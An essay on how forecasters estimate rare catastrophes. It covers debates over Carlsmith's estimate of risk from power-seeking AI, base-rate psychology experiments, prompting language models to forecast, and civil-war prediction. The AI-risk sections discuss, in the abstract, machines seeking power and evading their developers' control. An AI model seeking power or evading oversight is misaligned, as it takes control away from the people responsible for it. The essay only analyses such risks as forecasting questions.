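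The superforecasters' estimates are a better check, because they cover the overall risk as well as each step. Most superforecasters gave an overall estimate close to the product of their steps. The exceptions include one who gave step probabilities that multiply to 0.007% but an overall risk of 5%, and another who gave step probabilities that multiply to 0.4% but an overall risk of 15%. These forecasters may not have assumed the earlier premises were true when estimating the later ones, or they may have had other routes to catastrophe in mind. The group medians show no consistent bias. The product of the median step probabilities was higher than the median overall estimate in the first round and lower in the last, though the two need not match even if each forecaster is consistent.

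The number of steps also explains little of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares, his most worried reviewer. Soares used three steps, at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Carlsmith's three-step version gives about 5%, so they differ by a factor of about 17 even with the same number of steps. If Carlsmith had set each of premises two to five a tenth below its proper value, correcting them would raise his estimate from 5.1% to 7.8%, which matters but is still far below Soares's.

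In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers this number much too low. In Carlsmith's argument, one false premise is enough to avoid this kind of catastrophe. Soares objects that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If safety requires six independent successes, each 90% likely, the chance of failure is 47%. At 80% each, it is 74%.

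*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which an author makes a disaster look likely by listing many routes to it and slightly overestimating the probability of each. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance of at least one disaster, but if the true figure for each is 2%, the chance is 18%. If all ten depend on a single condition, so that either all of them occur or none does, the chance of disaster is no higher than that of one route. Ignoring such a common cause overstates the chance that at least one route occurs, just as it understates the chance that every step in a chain holds.

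Which structure is right depends on whether one successful safeguard would be enough, which we cannot learn by rewriting the premises. Carlsmith gave weight to early failures that might alarm people into acting, and noted that accidents had reduced the use of nuclear power and that countries had refrained from human cloning. But he also pointed out that climate change was still getting worse, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and largely agreed about climate change in the 1980s. Soares expected an incompetent response even after clear warnings. Historical evidence about how governments and companies react to warnings could therefore narrow this part of the disagreement.

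The forecaster Eli Lifland raised a related concern in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He thought asking how to avoid catastrophe leads to lower estimates than asking how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Humanity could get through 2070 unharmed without having reached such a state. His concern is a fair reason not to treat 5% as the whole risk, but it doesn't show that the estimate for 2070 is too low.

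### The argument from more capable species

A much shorter argument is that a more capable species displaces a less capable one, so building machines more capable than ourselves is dangerous. The usual example is chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, apparently because of differences in intelligence rather than strength. Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight" and uses it mainly as background to his six premises.

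The argument states only one step but relies on several assumptions. Intelligence must be what gave humans their power, and greater intelligence must also give machines power over the humans who design them. The machines must also have goals that conflict with human control. Stating these assumptions turns the short argument back into one with several steps. The argument also gives no probability by itself, though someone who finds it convincing would probably raise the probabilities of Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises together.

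Some evidence counts against a simple version of the law. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or help might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that culture and technology explain part of human dominance. Carlsmith thinks the strongest difference is that chimpanzees did not steer human evolution, whereas people can shape much of the process that produces an AI system. The analogy would be much weaker if developers kept control as their systems became more capable, including in situations where a system could gain by evading them, and stronger if developers repeatedly failed to keep control.

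We also need a reason to expect machines to compete with humans. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such theorems, including a 2015 theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares and a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Doubt about a proof isn't evidence that machines will leave people alone, but it means that we need other arguments or observations of actual systems to settle whether machines will compete with humans.

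### When the argument itself may be flawed

A forecaster can set out every premise carefully and still have a bad theory, or make a mistake in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this model uncertainty. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument about it is sound. The catastrophe can occur with A true or with A false, and these possibilities do not overlap, so

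P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, this becomes

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A risk assessment gives only P(X | A), the probability if its own argument is sound. Suppose this is 1 in a billion, that the chance of a serious flaw is 1 in 1,000, and that the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if there were one. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷,

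or about 1 in 10 million. That is a hundred times the calculated risk, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Many of these errors would not affect a paper's conclusion, and risk analysts may be more careful, but they are unlikely to be a million times more reliable.

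To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For an asteroid, the theory might be Newtonian mechanics. The model applies that theory to particular bodies with measured positions and speeds, and the calculations give the chance of a collision. Suppose, for illustration, that the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model has a 99% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculations have a 99.9% chance of being correct. The whole argument then has a 98.8% chance of being sound, which is again lower than the chance for any single part.

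Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong can raise or lower a moderate probability, but it will almost always raise an extremely small one. If an argument puts a risk at 1 in a billion, almost any estimate that does not rely on that argument will be higher. For the same reason, allowing for error lowers extremely high probabilities. A small estimate can still be useful, because independent arguments can support one another. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and they share nothing that could make both wrong, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

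The problem has arisen over particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning is wrong, and the risk would then be above 10⁻³⁷, the possibility of error adds more than 10⁻⁴⁰ to the total risk. A number this small can hardly describe how confident anyone should be about the world, though it can describe what follows from a theory.

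The correction changes Carlsmith's estimate only modestly. If his model has a 20% chance of being badly wrong, and the risk in that case is between 1% and 20%, his 5% rises or falls to between 4% and 8%. Thorstad's 0.00002% changes much more. A 1% chance of a flaw, with a 1% risk if there is one, would raise it to about 0.01%, roughly 500 times the original figure. The same reasoning would lower Soares's 77% to 63%, given a 20% chance of a flaw and a 5% risk in that case.

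P(X | not A) is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because it is the probability we would give the catastrophe if we didn't have the argument. A base rate could provide an estimate, although it is hard to choose a reference class. Broad evidence therefore still matters to a forecaster who starts from a detailed model.

### Missing parts of the model and harms nobody has listed

Errors in an argument's structure can persist even when people examine its individual numbers closely. An entrant in an essay contest on AI risk searched internet forums for formal models and found only one with a fully specified structure, Carlsmith's. That model treats the premises as a series of weighted coin flips and leaves out when each event happens. The entrant built a version in which the outcome depends on whether a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI, an unrelated disaster, or a solution that makes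 AI safe comes first. In thousands of simulations, with inputs from a 2022 survey of people concerned about AI risk, the estimated chance of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

It fell because in some simulations a solution or another disaster arrived before the AI catastrophe. This is good evidence that timing can matter as much as the usual disputes over individual probabilities. But the size of the effect depends on strong assumptions, especially that a solution arrives all at once and reduces the risk to zero. The survey also did not ask specifically about catastrophe by 2070. And we can't simply take a third off Carlsmith's 5%, because his 40% for the third premise already allows for decades of technical progress.

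Adding time to a model doesn't account for dangers its author never thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They are especially concerned about the practice of inferring future dangers only from past ones, which they call the Lucretius problem. They start from a standard insurance model, in which expected losses equal the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss per event. If analysts list dangers with a combined rate of 0.2% a year and miss others with a combined rate of 0.1%, they leave out a third of the expected events. The share of expected losses they leave out could be much larger if the missing events are the worst ones.

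Their remedy is to have one group write detailed scenarios and another, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate the probability and cost of each. The groups repeat the process, and decision-makers combine the results. The United States already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb in Atlanta containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and 100 pounds of TNT. The description specified the street corner, the wind and the area of contamination, so the insurers could work out which policies they would have to pay out on.

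Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the scenario writers and underwriters independent, and they expect the process to reduce both excessive pessimism and complacency. In their mathematical model, it gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than observed history alone, under certain assumptions about the cost of producing and judging scenarios. This is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't show that real underwriters can judge unprecedented events accurately. Experiments have found that people give too little weight to possibilities missing from a list, and that describing a possibility in more detail can make it seem more likely. Detailed scenarios could therefore lead underwriters to overestimate, because every added detail makes that exact scenario less probable. A probability for a car bomb at a particular street corner is useful only if the underwriters also estimate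 how many similar attacks it represents.

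## Controlled experiments on how people and language models use each kind

Forecasters usually see broad and detailed evidence together, so it is seldom clear from their results which kind they relied on. Experimenters can separate the two by giving a fact to one group and withholding it from another, or by wording the same question differently for two groups. Most of these experiments concern ordinary matters such as jobs, student essays and cars. A bias found there may be larger, smaller or even reversed when people judge an unprecedented disaster.

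### Engineers and lawyers

Kahneman and Tversky published the best-known experiment on base rates in 1973. They told two groups of about 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 100 professionals and written a short description of each. One group heard that the 100 were 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other heard the reverse. Everyone read the same five descriptions and gave the probability that each man was an engineer.

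A description has the same likelihood ratio in both groups, so only the prior odds should differ. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, calculate that the odds of the person described being an engineer should be (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times higher in the group with more engineers. If people give a probability of 50% when there are 30 engineers, they should give 84% for the same description when there are 70. The average answers were 50% and 55%.

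The participants understood the base rates. Without a description, the two groups answered 30% and 70%. But when they read a description that said nothing useful about the man's profession, they ignored the base rates and both groups answered about 50%.

The same mistake could be much more serious with rarer events. Someone who treats base rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 alike ignores a 111-fold difference in the odds. But the experiment used only two moderate base rates, so it doesn't show that people would make an error this large.

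Later work weakened the claim that people ignore base rates altogether. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) suspected that the result depended on whether participants believed the descriptions were picked at random. When participants drew the descriptions themselves, their answers came closer to Bayes' rule than when the experimenters only told them about the draw. In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Jonathan Koehler (1996) reviewed the wider literature and concluded that people almost always use base rates, but to a degree that depends on the task and how it represents the information. For example, base rates have more influence when people have learned them from experience. A published reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), found the critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and Bayes' rule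 as a standard.

Most likely, people often give base rates too little weight but seldom ignore them entirely. Forecasters of rare disasters are in one respect worse off than Kahneman and Tversky's participants, because nobody learns the frequency of nuclear war from experience. But the experimenters supplied a base rate that was correct by definition, so giving it less than full weight was always an error. A forecaster who gives little weight to the absence of nuclear war since 1945, however, may have good reasons to doubt that the period is the right reference class.

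### Predicting one's own work

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) studied the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. They asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took more than 55, and about 30% finished by the time they had predicted. Even their estimates for the case where everything went as badly as possible averaged 49 days.

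In a later study in the same paper, some students recalled how long similar assignments had taken them, then predicted how long the next one would take. Recall alone did not remove the bias, but the bias disappeared when students also had to explain how their past experience applied to the present assignment. Kahneman's curriculum expert had failed to make this kind of connection.

Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management*, describes a similar experiment on new college students, who on average expected to do better than 84% of their classmates. A second group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers. Their average expectation was 20% lower, or about 67% if the reduction is relative to the original figure. An accurate average for a whole class would be about 50%, so answering questions about facts the students already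 knew removed roughly half of the overestimate.

This is good evidence that people can know how past cases turned out and still not use that knowledge. But Buehler and colleagues also found that people did not underestimate how long other people would take, so the bias may not extend to forecasts of disaster.

### Causes missing from a list

Detailed thinking can also go wrong by leaving things out. Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that divide the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a fault tree for a car that won't start. It had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch, and on average put 7.8% under "all other problems".

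Other participants saw a tree without three of the named branches. The failures from those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so the share assigned to that category should have risen by the amount the first group had assigned to the missing branches.

| Branches removed | Share that "all other problems" should get | Share people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
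| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

People restored only about a sixth of the missing share in the first shortened tree and just over a quarter in the second. Skilled mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing.

A risk model for rare disasters can also look complete without its most important branch. Everyone in the experiment knew that cars have batteries, yet they failed to allow for a missing battery branch. People may do even worse when nobody has thought of the missing danger. However, the experiment compared people's answers with one another, not with repair records, so it shows that the answers were inconsistent but not that the longer tree gave more accurate ones. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged the same causes more important when they were presented as two branches instead of one.

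### Why a longer list raises the probability

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) explained such effects with support theory. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A happens rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support for each description. If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then

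s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Listing the parts usually brings more evidence to mind than naming the whole, so the judged probability rises although the event is the same.

Suppose "disaster" has a support of 1 and "no disaster" has a support of 9, so the probability of disaster is 10%. Splitting disaster into three routes with a support of 0.6 each raises its total support to 1.8 and its probability to 1.8/10.8, or 17%. If someone also lists the ways of avoiding disaster, and the support for "no disaster" rises by the same proportion to 16.2, the probability of disaster falls back to 10%. So the effect depends on which side has the longer list.

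In one experiment, 120 Stanford students estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Some judged a broad category, and others judged its parts. Natural causes were divided into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and unnatural causes into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

| | Whole category | Sum of the parts | Actual share |
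|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | 53% | 8% |

Listing the parts raised both estimates by 15 to 21 percentage points. This made the estimate for natural causes more accurate, because the students had started too low. The estimate for unnatural causes was already four times too high, so it got worse. The lists gave the students no new facts about mortality.

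Adding detail corrects a forecast when a short description led people to overlook real possibilities, but inflates it when they had already allowed for those possibilities or overestimate each one. A forecaster can't tell which is happening just from the rise in the estimate. Forecasts of rare disasters are especially prone to inflation because people struggle to assign very low probabilities to vivid possibilities, and the excess adds up over a long list of routes to disaster. Forecasters can guard against this by describing the ways of avoiding the catastrophe in equal detail, or by asking a separate group for the overall probability without showing them a list.

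### Imagining how history could have gone

Experts who believe in a broad law are susceptible to the same effect. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) studied professional observers of world politics. A covering law is a general causal rule used to explain particular events, such as the rule that nuclear deterrence prevents wars between great powers. Experts who were strongly committed to such a law and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out differently.

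In the experimental studies, however, many experts changed their views when they imagined particular alternatives, to their own surprise. One of the cases was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war. Experts who separately considered the various ways the crisis could have become violent thought violence more likely than those who judged it as a single possibility, as support theory predicts.

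Tetlock and Lebow warn that experts who rely only on a general law may treat a lucky escape as inevitable. They also warn that the more effort experts put into exploring alternatives, the greater the risk that they give too much probability to too many of them. Since nobody can rerun 1962, the experiment can't show whether the estimates became more accurate. It does show that describing the exceptions to a structural argument can make it much less persuasive, even without new evidence against it. This will probably also happen to forecasters who study near misses.

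### One survey question in two formats

When a probability is very small, the way a question is asked can affect the answer more than either kind of evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample answered in the form "a 1-in-X chance" after seeing ten examples of known probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

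The follow-up changed two things at once, so we don't know how much of the drop came from the examples and how much from the 1-in-X format. People answering in percentages may think in whole numbers, which makes 1% feel like the smallest answer above zero. The examples may also have suggested that an alarming event should have a probability close to that of the lightning strike or the future president.

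Neither median deserves much trust. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which gives a crude base rate of about 1 in 13,000 for extinction by 2100. The first median is about 650 times higher, and the second, 1 in 15 million, is more than 1,000 times lower. The base rate leaves out dangers that humans create, so it could easily be too low, but it still makes the second median look very optimistic.

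Experts and superforecasters may be less sensitive to the format, because many already had well-thought-out views about extinction. The survey covered only the public, so it provides no estimate of the difference. At least for lay opinion, a median extinction risk is close to meaningless unless it is reported with the exact question.

### Instructions to language models

This kind of experiment is easy to repeat with large language models, because one model can answer the same question under dozens of different instructions. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, after their training data ended. The control was a plain request for a probability,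 and the other 37 prompts added to it or changed it.

The "base rate first" prompt told the model to start from how often similar events had happened and adjust that frequency for the particular case. On average, it lowered the Brier score by 0.011 compared with the control (lower is better). The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so this was an improvement of about 5%. A prompt to estimate in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur reduced the score slightly more, by 0.014.

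Neither result was statistically significant in the main analysis. In a single test, a difference as large as the one for "base rate first" would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But testing 37 prompts gave many chances for a false positive, and correcting for this raises the figure to about 25%. (Schoenegger and colleagues also list 77%, apparently because they applied the correction twice, but neither figure is significant.) In a simpler analysis, both prompts were significantly better than the control even after correction, but that analysis is less reliable because it treats four models' answers to the same question as independent.

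Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts worse, raising the Brier score by 0.030, and the effect was significant in both analyses. This is strange because the prompt told the model to start with a prior and update it on specific information, much as "base rate first" did. The two prompts had opposite effects, so the principle of starting from a prior can hardly be at fault. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without being able to do it properly. The Bayesian prompt also made forecasts more extreme, on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. But step-by-step reasoning also produced more extreme forecasts, at 17 points from 50%, and seems to have done no harm.

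A second study added OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, models that work through a problem before answering, and tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions. None of the prompts clearly improved accuracy. Combining "base rate first" with step-by-step reasoning had an estimated effect of 0.000. A prompt written by superforecasters, which asked for odds under several related conditions, made the forecasts worse by 0.023.

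These models are now old, and they were weak forecasters, since answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The experiment also tests an instruction rather than the value of base rates. The models had to recall the frequency from memory and could have got it wrong, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's participants were given it in writing. Many of the questions, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer in a week, had no useful base rate beyond even odds.

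The study also can't show whether the prompt helps with rare disasters. When a disaster doesn't happen, the Brier scores of a 3% forecast and a 0.1% forecast differ by only 0.0009. The average effect in the main analysis was more than ten times that size and still couldn't be distinguished from chance.

### Giving the models more information

Giving a model a number has a clearer effect than telling it to look for one. In an experiment in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), models forecast events either from the question alone or after seeing an external probability. Seeing the probability improved the Brier score from 0.102 to 0.098 and reduced the average gap between the model's forecast and the external one from 12.6 to 7.2 percentage points.

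The models thus became more accurate partly by moving towards someone else's answer, which made them less useful as a second opinion. In a formula that combined the two forecasts, the coefficient on the model's forecast fell from 0.133 to 0.063. Showing forecasters a base rate before asking for their view would probably have a similar effect, making their individual forecasts better but less independent of each other. The comparison is inexact because an external probability, unlike a base rate, may already reflect details of the case.

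*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the models' access to case-specific news. Twelve models each forecast 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket, all from March to June 2026, at several dates before the outcome. In one condition the models had no tools. In another they could search and read news articles published up to the forecast date, and run calculations.

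The tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models. The score of the most accurate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 0.650 to 0.554. (These scores add up the errors over all possible answers, so they are higher than ordinary Brier scores for yes-or-no questions. Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771.) The market's forecasts were more accurate still, at 0.498. With tools, the models also became more accurate as an event went on, averaging 0.670 in its first third and 0.606 in its last third. Without tools, their average stayed near 0.769.

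Scores improved most between one forecast date and the next when there was more new evidence. The average improvement was 0.071 in the quarter of cases with the most new evidence and 0.007 in the quarter with the least. The amount of new evidence a model recorded predicted its improvement better than the number of searches it made.

This is strong evidence that current details help language models forecast near-term events. It doesn't show that details are better than base rates, because the models could also use the tools to look up past cases and calculate frequencies. It also doesn't isolate the effect of telling a model to take the outside view first, because it compared forecasting with and without tools.

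The choice of questions also limits how far the result applies to rare events. Ye and colleagues removed events with too little news coverage and events where the market probability of the correct outcome was already close to 100%. Both filters make sense for a test of research skill, but they exclude most unlikely events that never happen, and forecasters of rare disasters work almost entirely on questions about such events.

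## Predictions checked against the historical record

A civil war breaks out somewhere in most years. NASA and the American nuclear authorities estimated the risk of losing a Space Shuttle or melting a reactor core before such accidents occurred. Researchers can therefore compare forecasts of these events with what happened, which they can't do for a global catastrophe. The comparisons are not always clear-cut, because researchers have argued over which civil war model did best, and one conclusion depended on whether they smoothed a curve.

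### Four variables and a two-year forecast

The best-known structural model of civil conflict comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) tried to forecast civil wars, genocides and sudden collapses of democracy or central government. They counted 141 such episodes between 1955 and 2003 in about 7,500 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), a base rate of 1.9%.

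They borrowed a method from medical research on uncommon diseases. For each outbreak they picked three countries in the same region that stayed stable at the time, then looked for features that had set the unstable country apart two years earlier. Of the many variables they tried, they kept four:

- the type of government, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy
- infant mortality, relative to the world average
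- whether at least four neighbouring countries had major armed conflicts
- whether the government discriminated heavily against a minority

The type of government mattered most. The odds of instability were about 37 times as high in a partial democracy with bitterly polarised factions as in an otherwise similar full autocracy. Ethnic diversity, oil exports, inequality and inflation added nothing once the four variables were in the model. The researchers had expected to need a much more complicated model, but neural networks did not predict substantially better. They had only 117 usable outbreaks, and with so few cases a flexible model tends to fit chance features of its sample.

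The model correctly classified about 80% each of the outbreaks and the stable cases two years ahead. Its accuracy four years ahead was 75%. Goldstone and colleagues then asked how well an analyst would have done by applying the model to every eligible country each year from 1995 to 2004, with weights estimated only from earlier data. The analyst would have ranked the countries by risk and issued warnings for the top fifth.

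| | Instability began two years later | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth by risk | 18 | 233 |
| Other four-fifths | 3 | 992 |

The model put 18 of the 21 outbreaks in its top fifth, which is impressive for four variables. But only 7% of the countries it warned about had an outbreak, compared with 0.3% of the others. A warning had a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, which raised the probability of an outbreak from a base rate of 1.7% to only 7%. Predicting stability for every country would have been right 98% of the time and missed every outbreak, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a forecast of rare events.

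The test also wasn't entirely fair. Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003, so the analyst of 1994 would have benefited from knowledge of the following decade. Three of the four outbreaks they later added to their data also fell in the top fifth, which is some evidence that the problem isn't serious, but four cases are too few to be very reassuring.

A better test is how the model did on events after its publication. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model predicted relatively poorly in the more recent period. The Arab uprisings, which occurred in autocracies that the model treats as stable, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. This seriously limits structural arguments, because forecasters usually rely on them for the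 distant future, when the causes have had the most time to change.

The broad variables also contain some detail. Experts have to judge whether a country's politics is factional, and the political scientist James Vreeland objected that they count low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, as a sign of factionalism. The variable might then partly detect conflict that has already begun. Goldstone and colleagues checked this by adding separate measures of protest and violence, and the effect of government type hardly changed. The model is still structural in that it uses a few features that every country has, but its strongest variable depends on the judgment of people who know the countries well.

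### Event data and eleven civil wars

Structural variables are poor predictors of when a war will start. *The right kind of variance* (2014), a Predictive Heuristics blog post on conflict forecasting, gives the extreme example of the share of a country that is mountainous, which never changes. Income changes too gradually to explain why war starts in one month and not the next. *The shape of things to come?* finds a similar problem with measures of ethnic groups' grievances, and proposes adding data on what governments and their opponents are currently doing.

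Event data have become plentiful. The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), a database compiled from news reports, sorts events between pairs of actors into more than 300 categories, ranging from a denial of responsibility to ethnic cleansing. In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis (2020) used ICEWS to build a model based on theories of how conflicts escalate. They compared its forecasts with those of models that selected or combined events without such a theory, and with those of models based on countries' structural features. The forecasts covered the next month or the next six months.

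Blair and Sambanis measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case in which war broke out than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The theory-based model scored 0.82 over one month and 0.85 over six, and other versions of it scored up to 0.92. They found that the theory-based model beat the alternatives, and that over short periods information about the process of escalation could replace information about structure.

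Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, went through the same analysis and reached the opposite verdict. They made three main objections:

- Blair and Sambanis had calculated the AUC from smoothed curves instead of the raw ones that most researchers use.
- They had made mistakes in building two of the structural models.
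- They had scored their forecasts for early 2016 by whether a country was at war, and not by whether a war had started.

The third mistake makes prediction look easier, because a country already at war will usually still be at war a few months later. But the first mistake matters most. The curve plots the share of outbreaks a model predicts against the share of false alarms as the warning threshold falls. With few outbreaks, the raw curve rises in steps, and smoothing replaces it with a curve of an assumed shape. On the raw curves, several of the models without a theory did better than the theory-based one.

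In their reply, *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, Blair and Sambanis (2021) called this claim false and the criticisms misguided or inconsequential. They agreed that the dispute came down to smoothing, which they described as a minor technical question.

If a minor technical question determines which model scores best, the data probably can't show which model is better. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, note that the test data contained only 11 outbreaks, so moving one outbreak from the top of the ranking to the bottom can lower the AUC by 0.09. They calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 around the reported 0.85, and found that the theory-based model was not significantly better than its rivals.

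The models that beat the theory-based one on the raw curves also used event data. The reversal is therefore evidence against a particular way of choosing events, but little evidence about whether events predict better than structure. The faults in the structural models weaken the original claim that process can replace structure, but fixing them doesn't show that structure can replace process. Researchers on both sides expect theory to be useful in some cases, but disagree about whether it improved these forecasts.

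Another claim about civil war has held up much worse. Several papers in leading journals reported that complex machine-learning methods predict civil war far better than logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers with complete code and data and found errors in four, the only four that claimed a large advantage for the complex methods.

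The papers by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) all contained the same kind of error. Their data had many missing values (over 95% in one test set), and a program filled them in using information about whether a war had occurred, so the supposedly unseen test cases contained hints about their own outcomes. The table gives the AUC before and after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the error.

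| Paper | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The corrected results agree with Goldstone's finding that neural networks did not do much better than regression. But both kinds of model used the same structural facts about countries, so the comparison is about how to combine evidence, not which evidence to collect. The errors are also a reason to be wary of surprisingly accurate forecasts of past events, since nobody could have found them by reading the papers alone.

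### Countries that have long been at peace

Recent violence is the strongest single predictor of violence. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) uses monthly data on deaths from armed conflict around the world. In the month after fighting stops, the chance that it resumes is close to 40%. After two years without deaths it is about 0.5% a month, and after ten years about 0.2%. Almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of the previous conflict.

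A model can therefore score well by learning that violence often recurs where it has recently stopped, which most governments already know. Mueller and Rauh call predicting outbreaks in countries without recent violence the "hard problem" of conflict prediction. They test their own forecasts on the most extreme cases, outbreaks in countries that have been at peace for more than ten years.

The low base rate makes these cases hard to predict even when the evidence is good. Suppose a warning sign has a likelihood ratio of 20. It would raise the chance of an outbreak in the coming month from 40% to 93% in a country where fighting stopped last month, but only from 0.2% to 4% in a country at peace for over ten years. At 4%, 24 out of 25 such warnings would be false alarms.

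Mueller and Rauh looked for signs of coming conflict in more than four million newspaper articles. One program sorted the text into topics according to which words occur together. A second program, a random forest, then combined each country's topics with its history of conflict. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the cases by whether some measure is above a threshold. The trees mostly split on conflict history first, then on news topics when history no longer separated the cases.

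They report that the combination can forecast outbreaks even in countries long at peace. Some useful topics, such as trade, business and international relations, had no direct connection with violence. These topics tend to indicate lower risk, so a fall in their share of the news can be a warning. The prices of a country's export commodities did not predict outbreaks well, although they are central to recent research on the causes of conflict. A true cause can be a poor predictor if, for instance, it changes the risk only slightly.

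This is the clearest case in the civil war literature of detailed evidence adding something that the record of past conflict can't supply. Two features limit how far the result extends to rarer disasters. The study counts any month with at least one conflict death as conflict, so a single deadly terrorist attack in a peaceful country qualifies. Goldstone's data contain 141 episodes, while this definition gives 2,112 outbreaks, and a flexible program needs that many cases to learn from. Mueller and Rauh did find similar performance for outbreaks with at least 50 deaths. The main analysis also forecasts only a month ahead, and other analyses forecast up to a year ahead.

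How accurate such forecasts need to be depends on how they will be used. Mueller and Rauh describe a decision-maker who weighs the cost of intervening against the damage a war would do. If interventions are cheap and usually work, it makes sense to act on warnings even though many will turn out to be false. If interventions are expensive or often fail, it makes sense to intervene only in the few countries at highest risk.

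Detailed local data can improve forecasts of where violence happens without giving a useful early warning of where it will start. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* uses two decades of detailed records from Colombia and Indonesia, the two countries with the richest data of this kind, and hundreds of yearly risk factors to forecast violence one year ahead. Its models reliably identified places where violence was persistently high but predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly. Detailed histories that separated types of violence worked best, and rich social and economic data worked nearly as well in their place.

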